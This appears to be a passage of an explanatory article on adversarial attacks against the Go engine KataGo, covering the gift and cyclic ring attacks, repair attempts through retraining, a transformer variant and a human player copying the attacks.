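| December 2023 | second retrained cyclic | 13% | 65,536 | 27% |
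| May 2024 | bigger rings | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | bigger rings | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |

By the researchers' estimate, the last two networks are superhuman with only 64 visits.

### The gift attack

To find an attack that did not use rings, Tseng and colleagues went back to an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to build them, and trained it against the December 2023 network. At one stage, it dragged out 59 percent of games with long ko fights until they reached the 900-move limit, when the training program scored the board as it stood. The researchers counted such games as losses for the adversary, and later as worse than losses, until it stopped prolonging them. The finished adversary had a new attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

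The attack depends on superko, a rule against recreating an earlier position of the whole board. Most rule sets have some version of it, because otherwise a game could repeat forever. Under positional superko, the version used in these games, repeating a position is illegal no matter whose turn it was when the position first occurred.

In an example of the gift, Black, the adversary, has a surrounded group on the bottom edge with one eye elsewhere. Its stones here are on B1, B2, C2 and D2. White, the victim, has stones on D1, E2 and F1, while C1 and E1 are empty. Black can't make a second eye, because White answers C1 by connecting at E1. The group is therefore dead, and White doesn't need to play here.

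| Ply | Move | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | White C1 | White's stones on C1 and D1 have one liberty left, E1 |
| 2 | Black E1 | Black captures both stones |
| 3 | White elsewhere | White may not recapture at D1, since this would restore the position before ply 1 |
| 4 | Black D1 | C1 is now a second eye, and the group lives |

White would gain nothing from ply 1 even without superko, because recapturing would only restore the starting position with Black to move. KataGo had also trained with superko rules, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves they forbid. White can still recapture after making a threat elsewhere that Black has to answer, because the exchange changes the board. The attack therefore works best when White has few such threats.

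In a sample game from *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98 percent by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, which did no harm. After move 263 the adversary had one eye at the top, and an offer of two stones there would let it make a second. KataGo made that offer at move 344, and three moves later the adversary's whole group was alive. KataGo was still ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10½ points.

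The adversary's win rate drops sharply once KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits, because the damage follows within a few moves of the gift and a deeper search finds it. In a cyclic attack, by contrast, the decisive mistake can come many moves before the capture.

When the researchers told Wu about the gift attack, he tried its positions on older KataGo networks and found that they misjudged them too, which suggests that his training on rings had not created the error. The attack hardly worked against other networks, and Wu thought this was because the adversary had specialised in setting up the gift against one network.

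### Bigger rings

The December 2023 network was also vulnerable to cyclic attacks. Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network for several more months, regularly updating its opponent to the latest version of KataGo. The adversary then won 65 percent of its games against the December network at 4,096 visits. It built the same shape inside the ring in nearly every game, which suggests that Wu's training had left the adversary fewer ways to win.

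In February 2024 Wu added positions from both adversaries to KataGo's training. This repair worked faster than the first. Against the May 2024 network, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65 to 3 percent, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits.

The researchers then trained a third adversary, again starting from the May 2023 adversary. It learned to build larger, oblong rings and won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. The extra training took 293 days of V100 time, or 0.7 percent of the compute used to train KataGo, and the win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped.

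The new adversary also beat the older December 2023 network in 35 percent of games at 65,536 visits, compared with 27 percent for the adversary trained against that network. KataGo was therefore already vulnerable to the larger rings before the February repair, but the previous adversary had learned a narrower attack that did not use them.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's repairs depended on positions that people had written or collected. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the repairs, starting from the 2022 version of KataGo and the original adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the adversary until its win rate stopped rising, froze it, and trained the adversary against the repaired version.

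During each defence, KataGo played 18 percent of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. Since it learned only from its own moves, the games against the adversary supplied about a tenth of its training data. In preliminary tests, KataGo often became much weaker when self-play supplied 80 percent of the data or less, and it was slow to learn the defence when self-play supplied 95 percent or more. Even with the chosen mixture, the final network was 107 rating points weaker than the 2022 network at 4,096 visits and lost 66 percent of their games, though it was still far stronger than any human.

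The nine defences took 282 days of V100 GPU time, and the nine attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much. With 256 visits, each new victim soon won more than 95 percent of games against the adversary it had trained against, and it kept beating all the earlier ones. But it rarely won every game. In the last and longest defence, the victim's win rate stayed at about 97 percent throughout, although the adversary played badly by ordinary standards.

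Every adversary attacked a ring, and they differed mainly in the group inside it. The first made a small living group and led KataGo to build a ring with an eye. The second made a very large group. The fourth to sixth took territory and let KataGo invade it, and KataGo's invasion cut off a small group and closed the ring around it. The seventh and eighth put kos inside the ring, and the ninth put a small diamond there. KataGo had to learn the defence again each time, although a human would see all of these as the same problem.

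The final victim had never trained against the ninth adversary. The researchers also trained two new adversaries against the final victim, neither of which had access to the victims from earlier rounds.

| Adversary | Adversary's cost | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth in the series | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| New, from an early version | under 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
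| New, from the original cyclic adversary | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

The adversary trained from an early version that had learned nothing about rings still ended up attacking them. Tseng and colleagues named it after atari, the Go term for a group with one liberty left, because it leaves many of its own stones in that state. It leads KataGo to link parts of the ring with bamboo joints, a normally safe shape in which two pairs of stones face each other across a one-space gap. If the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the defender plays on the other and stays connected. The adversary finally threatens to split a joint, and KataGo connects as usual. This fills one of the ring's own liberties, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing any of several adversary stones in atari.

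The other new adversary began its games by passing several times. Tseng and colleagues noticed that when the adversary played Black, KataGo could have passed in reply and won immediately on komi, but a standard setting prevented this.

Both new adversaries used 600 visits per move against KataGo's 512, so they might have won by searching more. To check, the researchers reduced the search of these two and of the gift adversary. With 64 visits, the three won 55 to 91 percent of games, and with no search they still won 13 to 29 percent.

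The nine rounds gave some protection when KataGo searched deeply. At 4,096 visits, the original adversary had won 97 percent of games against the unrepaired network, while the two new adversaries won 4 and 5 percent after similar or less training. Only the ninth adversary, which had trained through the whole series, did well at that level. Tseng and colleagues warn that more training might have raised the new adversaries' win rates, because the original adversary had also made little progress for hundreds of days of computing before it suddenly began to win.

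The ninth adversary also beat the December 2023 network, which it had never played before, in 36 percent of games at 4,096 visits. Training on hand-chosen positions and training in automated rounds had therefore left some of the same errors in place.

### A transformer in place of convolution

Tseng and colleagues tested Wu's suspicion that convolution was partly to blame by replacing the convolutional layers of KataGo's network with a 16-layer vision transformer, while keeping its inputs and output layers. They trained the engine only on games it played against itself, which took 563 days of V100 time, and none of those games started from prepared ring positions.

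The transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional network and was weaker with the same amount of computation, but with enough search it played at the level of the best humans. The researchers estimated its rating at 3863 with 32,768 visits and 3974 with 65,536, while the highest human rating on record was 3877. It played 1,000 ranked games on the KGS server and rose to ninth place. It also beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, and split its two games with Ryan Li.

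The original adversary won 2.5 percent of games against the transformer at 512 visits, though it had never trained against one. After further training it won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. That further training alone took 409 days of V100 time, nearly three quarters as much as training the transformer itself. The result therefore shows that the transformer had the weakness, but not that the weakness was easy to find.

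For comparison, Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network in the same way. It was also highly vulnerable to the adversary trained against the transformer, so that adversary was not exploiting a weakness specific to transformers. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they became stronger, but the convolutional one did so at a lower level of play, which may mean that transformers are slightly more resistant.

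Sixteen layers might also have been too few to follow a large ring, so the researchers built a smaller one on an 11-by-11 board. Black was winning, but with 512 visits the transformer gave White an average winning chance of 79.9 percent. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the figure fell to 1.7 percent. With 2,048 visits, the transformer also evaluated the unbroken ring correctly.

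A network without convolution can also misjudge rings of stones, though a much deeper transformer might still learn to evaluate them. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause, because training only against an equal opponent may do little to encourage exploration.

An experiment from Taiwan complicates this explanation. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), by Ju, Wu and colleagues, compared a network of ten convolutional blocks with one of seven convolutional and three transformer blocks. Both learned from a million games between strong human players, not from self-play. Each network then played the original adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions taken from that adversary's games, all with a ring on the board. The attack succeeded against the purely convolutional network in 70 percent of games and against the mixed one in 24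 percent.

The convolutional network misjudged rings even though it had never played itself, so self-play cannot be the only cause. Rings are rare in both self-play games and human games.

The mixed network's improvement was incomplete. Ju and colleagues also had each network predict who would own the stones in the ring at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to +1 for Black. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. Predicting 0 for every stone would give an error of 1. The mixed network had thus mostly stopped making confident errors, but its predictions were still not reliable. The researchers also did not train a new adversary against it. KataGo's repaired networks had likewise done well until someone trained new adversaries against them.

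### Copying the new attacks by hand

Pelrine also studied the new adversaries' games and again played without a computer's help. He played the December 2023 network in each case except the last.

| Attack | Visits used by the engine | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | 1 | won, but failed several times at 256 and 512 visits |
| Second retrained cyclic | 512 | won after more than 20 failures |
| Bigger rings | 4,096 | won on the third attempt |
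| Cyclic attack on the transformer | 65,536 | won; the easiest of the four |

The gift attack was easy to set up when KataGo used more visits per move, but KataGo no longer offered the stones. Pelrine and his colleagues think the attacker has to balance the local position against the rest of the board. If there are valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo plays them instead of the gift, and if there are none, it searches the local position more and detects the danger. The trained adversary can apparently manage this balance up to a point, but a person can't.

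Pelrine won with the second cyclic attack by hiding the decisive threat behind a natural move. He had copied the adversary's shape many times before, but each time KataGo responded to the danger before he could capture the ring. In the game he won, he filled one of the ring's liberties with a move that also threatened to cut off a large tail of stones. KataGo let him take the tail, since it would still have been well ahead if the ring had survived. It could still have saved the ring by capturing part of the group inside, but it played elsewhere and lost. When the researchers gave KataGo 4,096 visits in the critical position, it made the same mistake.

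The larger rings did not need this disguise. Pelrine made a big inner group, let KataGo close the ring around it, and gave his stones outside the ring plenty of liberties. As in the original attack, these liberties meant that KataGo had to detect the danger earlier to capture any of the outside stones in time.

Tseng and colleagues propose a test for such errors. A hypothetical observer who knows everything can hand one of the engine's decisions to an ordinary human player, without telling the player what will happen next. The engine fails if the player would consistently and deliberately do much better. All the repaired engines fail this test, because even an amateur would nearly always find the right move. A player can usually counter the rings in these games by capturing the inner group, which has few liberties, and can counter the gift attack by not making the gift.

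### What Wu thinks the repairs can do

Wu used far fewer ring games than Tseng's team did. He also had to protect KataGo's ordinary strength, because its users mostly want a strong opponent or reliable analysis of normal games. Tseng and colleagues say they were more willing than he was to give up that strength. By late 2023, about 14 percent of KataGo's self-play games started from unusual positions, including the Flying Dagger and positions from human games. Rings accounted for only a few tenths of a percentage point of that 14 percent.

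In an undated Go Magic podcast interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says adding examples by hand mostly works. KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to misjudge. Even so, he says, "From a fundamental research perspective, the issue is still unsolved."

His reason is the number of possible cases. The outcome of a capturing race depends on how many liberties each group has, how many they share, how large their eyes are, whether there is a ko and how many groups are involved, among other things. If seven such features could each take four values, there would already be

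4⁷ = 16,384

kinds of race, before counting the different shapes a ring can take. Training can cover most of them and still leave a combination that the network gets wrong. A human, Wu points out, usually understands the idea after a few examples.

He also describes a rule of thumb that fails on rings. Players judge whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonally next to it. If the opponent holds two or more of them, the eye is usually false, because the opponent can cut off and capture part of the wall around it. In the two-headed dragon, a group forms a ring with two eyes that both look false by this test. But each part of the wall is also connected the other way round the ring, so the opponent can't cut it off, and the group lives. People also get this wrong at first, and a network that has learned the rule from ordinary groups may keep applying it to rings.

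Here the network evaluates a living group as dead, which is the opposite of its error in the cyclic attack. Training KataGo only to rate ring-shaped groups as less likely to survive would therefore replace some errors with others.

Tseng and colleagues are more hopeful about covering enough cases, because defending against any one known attack took little computing. The obstacle in their nine rounds was the computing needed to find the next attack. They suggest looking for methods that produce many different attacks with less computing, so that the engine can train against all of them.

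Researchers have also suggested training a varied population of players instead of one engine against itself. In one method, each new player learns to beat a mixture of the earlier ones, much as in fictitious play. A player trained this way might discover ring-shaped groups without being shown them. Another proposal is to let the engine keep learning while people attack it, which would at least force an attacker like Pelrine to keep changing his method. No one has shown that either idea works against cyclic attacks in full-size Go.

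### KataGo in late 2026

The May 2024 network was the strongest of its size, but KataGo's training site had already begun offering a larger, stronger convolutional network that month. Tseng's team did not attack it because their modified software couldn't run it without extra work. In April 2026, the site added an even larger network from outside contributors.

KataGo then changed to transformers. Version 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026, eight days after Shin's match ended, was the first official version to support them. The site described them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier networks. In late August the project uploaded the first transformers to its main training run and prepared to use them for self-play. By 15 September training was going well, though the developers thought a fault in it was still limiting the transformers. In November the newest network was a transformer,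 and it was also the strongest network with a reliable rating.

Nobody appears to have published a test of these networks against any old or new cyclic adversary. The site's announcements do not mention rings, and the share of training games that now start from positions with rings is unclear.

The earlier transformer's defeats are weak evidence of how such a test would go, because that engine had no ring positions in its training, while KataGo's project has been collecting them for almost four years. The number of data rows in a network's file name roughly indicates how much training material has accumulated. It was about 3.1 billion when training on rings began, 4.3 billion for the May 2024 network and 6.5 billion for the newest. If the share of ring positions stayed about the same, the project has produced nearly three times as many since December 2022 as it had by May 2024. Ju and colleagues'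 results also suggest that transformer layers help a network judge rings when it has seen few of them.

On the other hand, every repaired version of KataGo that researchers attacked had also stopped the attacks known at the time, yet each lost to a new adversary. KataGo's own ratings cannot settle the question because they come from games between KataGo networks. The project uses a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but it did not train any of them to build rings.
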